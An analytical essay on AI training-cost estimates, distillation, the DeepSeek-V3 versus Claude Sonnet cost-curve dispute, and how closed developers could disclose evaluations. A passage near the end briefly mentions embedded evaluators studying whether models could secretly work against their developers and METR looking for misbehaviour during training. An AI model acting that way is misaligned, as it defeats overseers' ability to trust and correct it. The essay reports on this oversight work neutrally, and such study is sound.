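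The cost of a final training run can also leave out a large amount of computing used to produce the training data. The K2 Team's pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training. If a model with 30 billion active parameters had written all of it, at two operations per parameter per token, that would have taken 6 × 10²³ operations, a quarter as many as training the team's largest model. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training, so it could well have taken more than a quarter as much chip time. The K2 Team can spread this cost over several models because the models share much of the data.

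Company budgets are a poor guide to the cost of a single closed model in 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing this year, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI divided this as it did its 2024 budget, about $3.5 billion would go to final training runs. But it may now spend a much larger share on serving users, and nobody outside the company knows how many models the money would cover.

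A larger budget doesn't guarantee a larger final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Cottier and colleagues had extrapolated from earlier models that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. That projection may still prove right for the most expensive run, but it doesn't justify assuming that any particular closed model cost that much.

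### What distillation leaves off the bill

A developer that trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs pays for the outputs and for the student's training. Another company may already have paid to train the teacher, and the student's training cost does not include that expense.

DeepSeek used its own internal version of R1 to help train V3, which is part of the reason V3's post-training took only $10,000 of computing. If the internal R1 cost as much to train as the released one, including it would add about 5% to V3's training cost. Leaving out the teacher model's cost matters more when the teacher is a rival's model that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei has said that Anthropic trained Sonnet without any larger or more expensive model. If that is true, Sonnet has no hidden cost of this kind.

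In January 2025, Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models. Patel and colleagues wrote that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers later said that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs. Both claims could be true, because text written by OpenAI's models is common on the web and could have entered V3's training data without DeepSeek requesting it.

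Denain and Wu recount a more specific accusation that Anthropic made in February 2026. Anthropic said that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind its count. The accusation also doesn't show that DeepSeek used Claude to train V3, which came out more than a year earlier.

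At 1,000 tokens each, thirteen million exchanges contain 13 billion tokens, only 0.1% of V3's pre-training text. They could matter much more in post-training. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek used only 800,000 examples to teach smaller models to reason like R1, and Guo and colleagues report that the resulting models outperformed the original developers' own versions. But DeepSeek could use R1's full reasoning, whereas someone distilling a closed model may get only its final answers, as Amodei notes of OpenAI's o1, and so learn less from each exchange.

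Denain and Wu looked for signs of distillation in company spending. A developer that distills its rivals' models should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its research computing. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's is only 12.3%. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind those models. Denain and Wu say three companies are too few to draw a conclusion from. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they don't treat this as strong evidence of distillation, since the model could have picked it up from AI-written text on the web.

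Whether to count the teacher's cost depends on what the estimate is for. Someone predicting what MiniMax will spend on its next model should leave it out, because MiniMax won't pay it. Someone asking whether MiniMax could reach the same level without a teacher should add the cost of replacing it, such as more experiments and more examples from human experts. That could be much less than the teacher's full training cost, since MiniMax would be replacing only the outputs it used. But if the replacement cost is large, closed developers could make open-weight models lag further behind by blocking distillation, even if open-weight developers' training budgets stayed the same.

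## How scaling-curve claims depend on the chosen benchmarks

According to their developers' figures, DeepSeek-V3's final training run cost 4 to 9 times less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Whether that was remarkable depends on how far training costs had fallen generally in the meantime. Amodei argued in January 2025 that it was not, calling V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". His argument relies on Sonnet's cost, which he gave only roughly, and on how much worse V3 performed, which varies greatly with the choice of benchmarks.

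### Amodei's argument as a calculation

A scaling curve relates spending on training to performance. In Amodei's invented example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Better methods shift the curve. An improvement with a compute multiplier of 2 halves the cost of a given performance, so the 40% model now costs $5 million. Amodei writes that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and very occasionally about 10. Four multipliers of 1.2 have about the same effect as one of 2, since 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1. Companies then spend the savings on better models, so their training budgets keep growing.

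Amodei guesses that the cost of a given performance falls by a factor of about 4 a year, so he would have expected a model as good as Sonnet to cost a quarter to a third as much by January 2025. He also judges V3 to be worse than Sonnet by a factor of about 2 "on the scaling curve", meaning that Anthropic could have reached V3's level for half of what it spent on Sonnet. Together, the two factors imply that V3 would normally cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

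In general form, the calculation is

expected ratio = r^t × q

where r is the yearly fall in the cost of a given performance, t is the number of years between the two training runs, and q is the discount for V3's lower quality. V3 is ahead of the trend if Sonnet's cost divided by V3's is higher than the expected ratio. V3 cost $5.576 million and Sonnet "a few $10M's". With r = 4 and t = 10 months, the results are:

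| Quality discount | Expected ratio | Sonnet cost $20 million (actual ratio 3.6) | Sonnet cost $30 million (5.4) | Sonnet cost $50 million (9.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 3.2 | ahead | ahead | ahead |
| q = 2 | 6.3 | behind | behind | ahead |
| q = 4 | 12.7 | behind | behind | behind |

V3 is exactly on trend at q = 1.1, 1.7 or 2.8, depending on Sonnet's cost, so a modest disagreement about quality is enough to change whether V3 is ahead of the trend or behind it. If Amodei counted only the loss in value of Anthropic's own chips, the actual ratio could be 7 to 18, and V3 would be ahead of the trend in every case at q = 2.

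Amodei knows what Sonnet cost, and he wrote that V3 was on trend at best. If the expected cost ratio is 8, his statement implies that Sonnet cost at most 8 × $5.576 million, or about $45 million. A reader who trusts him can narrow the range slightly, but can't then use the narrower range to check his conclusion, because it already assumes that conclusion.

### Which dates count?

Amodei's factor of 3 to 4 covers the 9 to 12 months between Sonnet's training and his essay. But DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December, only 7 to 10 months after Sonnet, so V3 had less time to benefit from falling costs. The difference changes how expensive Sonnet must have been for V3 to be ahead at q = 2:

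| Time between training runs | Fall in cost (r = 4) | Expected ratio at q = 2 | V3 is ahead if Sonnet cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2 | 4.5 | $25 million |
| 10 months | 3.2 | 6.3 | $35 million |
| 12 months | 4.0 | 8.0 | $45 million |

"A few $10M's" could mean any of these amounts.

The two versions of Sonnet cause a larger problem. Amodei's dates fit the June 2024 version, but the clearest public evidence of a coding lead is for the October version. Using the June version for t and the October version for q raises both numbers, which makes V3 look less impressive. Anthropic released the October version only two months before V3. If the training runs were also two months apart, costs would have fallen by a factor of 1.26 instead of 3.2. Outsiders don't know when Anthropic did the extra training for the October version, or what it cost.

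Amodei also calls V3's saving less steep than an earlier price cut, when Anthropic sold Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a better model than GPT-4, for about a tenth of GPT-4's original price. But Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4. At the same rate, prices would fall by a factor of 4.6 in 10 months, so V3's saving was steeper if V3 was as good as Sonnet and Sonnet cost more than about $26 million to train. The comparison is loose because an API price also depends on profit margins and the cost of running the model.

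### Measuring the quality discount

A tester could measure q by plotting many models' scores on a benchmark against the computing that went into training them. If the score rises by s points for each tenfold increase in computing, then

q = 10^(gap / s)

where the gap is Sonnet's score minus V3's. Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, gives a slope of about 12 points for GPQA Diamond, once training exceeds 10²⁴ operations, and about 17 points for the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. No comparable slope is at hand for the two coding tests below, so the table uses the 20 points per tenfold increase from Amodei's invented example. The scores come from DeepSeek's comparison with the October Sonnet.

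| Benchmark | Sonnet's lead (points) | Slope (points per tenfold computing) | q | Expected ratio after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.9 | 12 | 3.1 | 9.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 8.8 | 20 | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| Aider polyglot | −4.3 | 20 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| MATH-500 | −11.9 | 17 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

On GPQA Diamond, V3 is behind the trend even if Sonnet cost $50 million. On MATH-500, V3 could have cost more than Sonnet and still matched the same trend, but it cost several times less. The two coding tests also lead to opposite conclusions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* shows a similar reversal in factual knowledge, with V3 trailing Sonnet on English questions and leading on Chinese ones.

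These values of q are rough. If Sonnet's lead on GPQA Diamond were 3 points smaller or larger, which could happen by chance, q would be 1.7 or 5.5. MATH-500 includes easier problems than the ones behind Denain's slope, and Denain describes the trend in mathematics as much noisier. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line through models of different ages is too steep. Correcting Denain's two slopes for this would raise q on GPQA Diamond and lower it on MATH-500.

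V3's mathematics score also comes partly from R1, since DeepSeek reports that distilling R1 into V3 notably improved its reasoning. The MATH-500 result therefore overstates what V3's own training compute achieved, though a buyer who wants a model for mathematics still benefits from the distillation.

### Easy tests and hard tests

A straight line can fit only the middle part of a benchmark, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. Over a wider range the curve is S-shaped. Suppose that ten times the computing triples a model's odds of solving a task, and that the stronger of two models has an advantage equal to 4 times the computing. Its odds are then higher by a factor of

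3^(log₁₀ 4) ≈ 1.94

on every test. Someone who reads the difference off a straight line of 20 points per tenfold increase would get:

| Test | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap (points) | Estimated q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nearly saturated | 95.0% | 97.4% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| hard | 50.0% | 66.0% | 16.0 | 6.3 |
| almost impossible | 5.0% | 9.3% | 4.3 | 1.6 |

The true value is 4 in every row. The straight line gives a value that is too low near either end of the scale and too high in the middle.

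Fitting the S-shaped curve itself removes this distortion in principle, but it doesn't help much near the ceiling. On a 500-question test, the 2.4-point gap has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and an error of that size changes the estimate of q from 4 to anywhere between about 2 and 15. MMLU, on which V3 and Sonnet nearly tied, has this problem, and faulty questions can put the practical ceiling well below 100%.

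This matters for Amodei's q because he doesn't explain how he chose 2, except to call it "quite generous to DeepSeek-V3". Just before, he mentions Sonnet's lead in internal and external evaluations, so his judgement probably rests partly on tests that outsiders can't see. Anthropic's internal tests were probably harder than many public ones, because developers have little use for a test that their models have already saturated. Harder tests would tend to show a larger q, even if Anthropic hadn't chosen them to favor Claude.

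### Can one curve cover every skill?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* supports the idea of a single curve. Across 15 benchmarks, the median correlation between models' rankings was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for those in different fields. But the data include models released years apart, and a much newer model is better at almost everything, so these correlations don't show that two models of similar age, such as V3 and Sonnet, will rank the same way on different benchmarks.

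*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, a test with images. The paper also cites an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that general capability and a second factor explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. He named the second factor "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Compared with Sonnet, V3 has roughly the opposite profile, at least in coding and mathematics.

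Amodei called the scaling-curve numbers "a crude average that ignores a lot of details" and said that they leave out Claude's strengths in coding and in talking with people. This caveat weakens his estimate, because if q = 2 doesn't include the coding lead, it must come from other skills, and Sonnet has few clear leads outside coding in DeepSeek's table.

An overall index gives another way to estimate q. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method behind Epoch's ECI and fits the relation

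capability = k × ln(computing) + b

where b measures the quality of a developer's methods and data. The average k is 0.168. Two models' capabilities therefore imply a discount of q = e^(gap / k). The paper gives 1.77 for GPT-4o, 1.81 for the June Sonnet and 1.97 for the October one. It doesn't list V3 among its examples, but Epoch's October 2025 edition of the ECI does, at 132.3 points. Matching the two scales at the June Sonnet and GPT-5 puts V3 at about 1.91. The same conversion gives the October Sonnet 1.96, almost exactly the paper's value.

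On this scale, q is about 0.6 against the June Sonnet and 1.4 against the October one. Against GPT-4o, which Amodei also counted as better than V3, it is only about 0.4. One ECI point changes q by 28%, so an error of a point or two in the index could mean that q is really 2 for the October Sonnet. For the June version, the error would have to be about 5 points.

### How fast do costs fall?

The trend itself is also uncertain. Amodei says that his team's 2020 paper put the gain from better algorithms at 1.68 times a year. His figure of 4 is a guess that allows for faster progress since then and apparently for better hardware. Published estimates vary much more:

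| Source | Evidence | Yearly factor r | Expected ratio after 10 months (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Amodei | personal guess | 4 | 3.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 benchmarks | 6 | 4.5 |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | judgement from the literature | 10 | 6.8 |
| MIRI, median | Artificial Analysis index, 2023–2025 | 16 | 10 |
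| MIRI, weighted average | same | 60 | 30 |

At equal quality, V3 is well ahead of the trend under the lowest estimate, but behind it under either of MIRI's estimates, even if Sonnet cost $50 million. All the figures except Amodei's measure computing rather than dollars, so any savings from cheaper hardware would be additional.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models and tested how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and from an older collection called Penn Treebank. They started from a known scaling law for the prediction error L:

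L = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants to estimate. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year, then estimated how fast. The computing power needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. If hardware performance at the same price also doubles every two years, the combined factor is 3.8 a year, close to Amodei's guess.

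Predicting Wikipedia text is a poor measure of what Sonnet and V3 do because it involves no software repair or mathematics. The estimate also excludes post-training, and Ho and colleagues could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers more skills, but it needs k to convert capability into computing. It estimates k from four models in each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of one generation share methods and data. The first two generations imply r values of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 implies 20. Other methods in the paper give central estimates from 2.7 to 20.

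The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. When the researchers repeated the fit with random selections of their benchmarks, the yearly growth in capability ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units, around a main estimate of 0.55. The relative effect on r could be much larger, because the paper calculates r by taking the part of this growth that comes from better methods, about 0.3 units, dividing it by k and taking the exponential. If all the variation fell on that part, r would range from about 3 to 10.

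### Catching up with an earlier model

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, measures catch-up progress, or how quickly the computing needed to match an existing model falls. For each level of Artificial Analysis's index, it finds the models that reached that level with less computing than any earlier model, then fits a line through their computing and release dates. The estimate includes gains from distillation and from copying methods that others have already shown to work. DeepSeek-V3 was catching up with American models, so this is arguably the right kind of trend for Amodei's argument.

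The slopes are very unstable, however. In the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the yearly factor is 2 at an index score of 50 and about 30,000 at a score of 45. Some lines are fitted to only two or three models. The index also consists mainly of recent tests, including tests of tool use, for which hardly anyone trained models two years earlier. Early models therefore needed a lot of compute to reach scores that later developers could target directly, which makes r higher than it would be on older tests.

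A commenter on the post objected that two models notorious for inefficient training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high result. When the post's author removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method overestimated progress. Their final forecasts for the following year were similar, a factor of 20 from the author and 13 from the commenter. The author's 80% interval runs from 2 to 200.

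*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay by a researcher who worked on several of these estimates, puts r at 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. For ten months and equal quality, that interval gives an expected ratio of 1.8 to 26. All of V3's possible cost ratios fall within that range, so with this estimate of r the test can't show whether V3 was ahead or behind.

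Most of these estimates are also flawed as tests of DeepSeek. MIRI's data run to September 2025 and include DeepSeek models on the efficiency frontier. DeepSeek therefore helped create the trend, so the trend can't show that DeepSeek's achievement was ordinary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also uses models released after V3. Only the estimate by Ho and colleagues rests entirely on models released before V3, and it is the most favorable to V3.

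A single r may not exist. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design. The switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of computing. According to Epoch AI's essay, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending this trend to 10²³ operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸, and V3's training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

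If improvements help large models more than small ones, the old and new scaling curves aren't parallel. The formula r^t × q then no longer holds, because q depends on whether we measure it along Sonnet's curve or V3's, and r depends on how much compute the model uses.

### The case that V3 was ahead of the trend

V3 compares most favorably with the trend if we use one version of Sonnet throughout. Amodei's dates and cost seem to describe the June version, and the ECI gives q = 0.6 for V3 against that version. With his r of 4 and a gap of 10 months, the expected cost ratio is about 1.8. The actual ratio was between 3.6 and 9.0, so V3 cost between a fifth and a half of what the trend predicts. This calculation uses no internal evaluations and accepts Amodei's figures for everything except quality.

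Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B also avoids relying on Sonnet's undisclosed training cost. Meta used 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek for a model that was no better, and released it only five months before V3. With r = 4, training costs should have fallen by a factor of 1.8 in five months. Even MIRI's factor of 60 a year gives only 5.5, half the 11-fold difference in chip-hours.

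But Llama may be a poor starting point for the trend, because it lacks V3's mixture-of-experts design. If closed developers already had more efficient methods, V3 could be much more efficient than Meta's models but only as efficient as Anthropic's. Amodei suggests something similar, writing that American companies were also achieving the usual cost reductions, but he gives no training costs that would let outsiders confirm it.

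His conclusion that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that" is therefore stronger than the public evidence supports. That evidence is about equally consistent with V3 being on trend and with it being a few times ahead. His more modest claim, that V3 didn't fundamentally change the economics of language models, is much better supported. The popular comparison of $6 million with billions implies a cost ratio of several hundred, while even the fastest trend in the table gives only 30.

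## What disclosure would settle the comparison

Anthropic could have let readers check much of Amodei's comparison of Sonnet with V3 without publishing a single question from its internal tests. These are five things a closed developer could disclose, from least to most revealing:

| Disclosure | Doubt it removes | Doubt it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of internal tests and the rule for choosing which to report | whether the developer picked its best results | how large the lead is; whether the count is true | almost nothing |
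| The open-weight model's scores on the same tests, with error bars | how large the lead is and whether chance explains it | whether the tests favor the developer's own model | staff time and computing |
| A dated cryptographic commitment to tasks and scores | whether the developer changed them later | whether the scores were right to begin with | almost nothing |
| The result for each task, without its text | whether a few tasks produce the whole lead | whether the tasks are fair | rivals learn where their models fail |
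| A test run by an outside body | whether the developer ran both models honestly | whether the outside body had enough access | money, delay and some exposure of the tasks |

### How the disclosures work

The number of tests is useful only if the developer decided which tests to report before it saw the results. One suitable rule is "We report every test that we run on all release candidates." A rule such as "we report the most informative tests" would still let the developer choose after seeing the results.

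A closed developer can easily score an open-weight model on its internal tests, because it can download the weights and run them on its own machines without any questions leaving the company. But the developer uses those tests to decide which version of its own model to release, which gives that model an advantage on them. It could reduce this bias by reporting scores on tests it wrote after finishing the model.

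A cryptographic commitment lets a developer keep an evaluation private and later prove that it hasn't been changed. The developer puts its tasks, marking rules and scores in a file, adds a long random string, and runs the file through a hash function to produce a short code, which it publishes. Nobody can work back from the code to the file, and changing a single character of the file would produce a different code, so an auditor who sees the file later can check that it is the original. Without the random string, if the file contained only "14 of 20", a rival could hash all 21 possible results and see which one matched.

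The developer should commit to the tasks before it runs the models, and to the scores afterwards. It also has to say in advance how many commitments it will make, or it could make ten and open only the best one. If it hashes each task separately, an auditor can open a random sample. Suppose 10% of 500 tasks are faulty. A sample of 30 has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one faulty task. The other 470 tasks stay secret.

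Per-task results give the comparison smaller error bars than totals do. Suppose a closed model solves 60 of 100 tasks and an open-weight model solves 45. If we know only the totals and treat them as independent, the 15-point lead has a standard error of about 7 points. If we also know that both models solved the same 42 tasks, only the closed model solved 18, and only the open-weight model solved 3, the standard error falls to 4.3 points, which makes the lead 3.5 times its standard error instead of about twice.

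UK AISI / CAISI published something close to this for ExploitBench. Their table gives the number of tasks, out of 41, on which a model reached each stage of an attack.

### Developers that have tested rivals' models

Moonshot has published a rival open-weight model's score on xdev-bench-hard, an internal test that uses recently discovered flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. According to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks and the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro meant for public download solved 81.0%. Moonshot also reported that GPT-6 Astra had a lower error rate than K3.1 Pro on its internal test of invented answers (5.5% against 8.3%). Both results are unfavorable to Moonshot, which makes them easier to believe.

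In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's released models and published the results, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* describes. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. The companies tested for flattery, help with misuse and similar problems, so the results are little help in judging which company's models were more capable.

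OpenAI has since published results from a private test that does measure a kind of ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well OpenAI's models predict the next token in the company's own code, before any training in reasoning. On log-perplexity, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct token was e^(−0.76), or 47%, for the recent model and 37% for GPT-3.5.

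Microsoft then ran its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same code, with OpenAI's permission. It scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a statement Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The two companies' scores are directly comparable because both use the same tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens.

With different tokenizers the comparison can go badly wrong. Suppose another model predicts the whole text exactly as well as MAI-2 Base, but its tokenizer cuts the text into 10% more tokens. Its score per token is then 0.819 / 1.1, or 0.745. That would make it look better than the OpenAI model at 0.76, which was the first to produce a stream of new mathematical results. Microsoft suggests reporting bits per byte instead:

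bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The number of bytes is the same for every model, so the choice of tokenizer no longer matters. A closed developer could publish this figure for any open-weight base model without revealing its own code.

The result still wouldn't settle which finished model is better. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart and most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training. OpenAI's models may also predict OpenAI's code better if they trained on similar code.

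OpenAI acknowledges that publishing gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. A newly listed developer may also face legal risks. Zvi suggests that Anthropic, which was in a quiet period until December 14 after its stock market listing, might have found it risky to publish a similar graph before then. That risk is a reason to delay publication, though Microsoft, also a listed company, published its score.

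### Testing by governments

The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led V3 in coding, was also the first model that the American and British institutes tested jointly before release. They published the results that November. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that Sonnet completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the harder "apprentice-level" ones. The institutes compared it with the older Sonnet, o1-preview and GPT-4o, all of them closed. V3 didn't exist yet, but the institutes could have included Llama 3.1 405B. That would have given the public an independent comparison of a closed and an open-weight model a month before the dispute with DeepSeek began.

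By July 2026, the institutes were making such comparisons. In their joint test of Kimi K3, with the closed models' filters switched off, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, and the best closed models reached step 28.5. This test provided the last disclosure listed in the table, but only for cyber skills.

The institutes depend on voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, under one such agreement, CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, later found two new security flaws in it, and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. Such testing makes a product safer but doesn't produce a score that can be compared with an open-weight model's.

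### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both voluntarily promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic first chose the consultancy Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Later that month, both developers signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

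METR has the deepest access so far. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require METR to redact narrow kinds of information but can't veto its findings, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its approval to publish. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company says it relies on evaluators instead of publishing everything itself because details of computing and training are commercially sensitive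 and some safety information could help malicious users.

OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on November 16. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will review its alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of its models. Zvi welcomes the work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concludes that the evaluators' access falls well short of an employee's. Transluce, for instance, may not share results about internal-only models with the public.

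These four projects are about alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. None is designed to compare OpenAI's models with anyone else's, and a well-aligned model can be better or worse than DeepSeek's models at software repair.

Embedded evaluators could still help with the comparison, because they may be able to see which tests a developer ran but didn't report. For example, if METR confirmed that Anthropic had run 30 internal tests on both its own model and K3.1 Pro, and that Anthropic's model led on 21, readers would no longer have to rely on Anthropic alone for the count. METR could confirm this without access to the model's architecture.

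Anthropic's February 2026 risk report discusses how far AI might speed up AI research. According to METR, it relies heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal evaluation suites and a staff survey. In its review, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the survey's sample size and framing, among other things. METR takes no payment for such work, though its *Featured Research* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access and tokens.

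### What the law makes developers publish

Legal duties to publish mostly concern risk. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed those risks. A developer can comply without publishing a coding score or mentioning a competitor. The Decoder lists both SB 53 and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic supported.

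The European Union's AI Act comes closer to what a comparison needs, but much of the information goes to regulators rather than the public. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must document their evaluation results and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. The public gets a summary of the training content. This helps somewhat in assessing contamination because it describes the main sources of data, but it's too coarse to show whether the training data included a particular test question.

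Amodei now wants mandatory outside tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder. The cybersecurity and AI research tests measure risks, but also abilities that people pay for. If a law required the same tests for open-weight models and made the scores public, the results would also show the gap between closed and open-weight models in those two fields.

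### Access, worn-out tests and unequal rules

Critics of OpenAI's programme say the company still controls too much of what evaluators see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to and withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

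This objection is serious for alignment, where an employee's passing remark may point to a hidden problem. It is weaker for capability scores, because a tester needs only working access to both models, enough computing power and control over the questions. But finding out how many unfavorable results a developer left out requires internal records. Under the agreements, readers can at least learn of some refusals. If OpenAI declines to confirm something Apollo heard from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

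Developers can also object that disclosure makes their tests less useful over time. Publishing a count or a single score doesn't reveal any test questions, but publishing a long series of scores could weaken a test somewhat, since a rival could submit many versions of its model and keep the one that scored best. A developer can avoid this by publishing only one score for each released model.

The fairest approach is to apply the same standard of evidence to every developer's claims, though this is hard to do. Demanding a full technical report from DeepSeek while accepting one sentence from Anthropic would punish the more open company. But the rules can also favor open-weight developers. The duties in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act depend on whether a company has annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to Lawfare, so a smaller company could release an equally capable model without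 the same duties. Moonshot's internal tests are also as closed to outsiders as Anthropic's.

### Grading a claim about the gap

A reader can grade any such claim in five steps:

1. Identify the exact version of each model, and check that it is the one people can use or download.
2. Find out who chose the tests and whether they reported all the results.
3. Check the harness, effort setting and safeguards for each model.
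4. Look for someone without a stake in the result who has repeated the test.
5. Compare the lead with its margin of error, and limit the claim to the skill tested.

The evidence is strong if an outsider has run both models and found much the same result as the developer. It is moderate if only the developer has run them but others can repeat the test, weak if only the developer can run it, and weakest if the claim comes without scores.

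Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October 2026 with results from its own tests. News.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that these results put the model just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at programming and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. News.at noted that nobody had independently checked the scores.

The disclosure would need to state which version produced the launch scores, because Moonshot trained the downloadable model without its cybersecurity data. If the scores came from a version trained with that data, the downloadable model might do slightly worse on other coding tests too.

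Moonshot chose the tests, and readers don't know how many results it left out. Its set-up for the earlier Kimi K3 suggests that it tried to be fair to rivals. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it ran K3 in its own harness but credited each rival with its best score from any harness, according to the notes in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Digital Trends' *New open-weight AI from China is toppling the best of OpenAI* reports that Moonshot also warned that Claude Fable 5's results might include answers from a fallback model, and that safeguards might have affected GPT-5.6 Sol's. Either problem could make a closed model look worse than it is.

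The evidence for this test is strong because Artificial Analysis measured K3.1 Pro's 67% itself, but the 0.7-point difference between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 is too small to tell which is better.

The broader claim about programming has much weaker support. *DAYJOB*, from the data company Surge AI, reports a test of software judgement in which agents have to choose designs, spot hidden risks and recognise when technically correct code is still the wrong thing to ship. It lists 16.7% for K3.1 Pro, 45.6% for Opus 5.5 and 31.1% for Astra. With 60 tasks, the 29-point gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 has a standard error of about 8 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between K3.1 Pro and Astra is a little under two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

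K3.1 Pro's progress since K3 was also very uneven. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 13% to 65.7%, multiplying the odds of success by about 13. Its score on Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks rose from 56% to 61%, multiplying the odds by only 1.2. Moonshot may have trained K3.1 Pro heavily on command-line work, or K3 may have mishandled Terminal-Bench's format.

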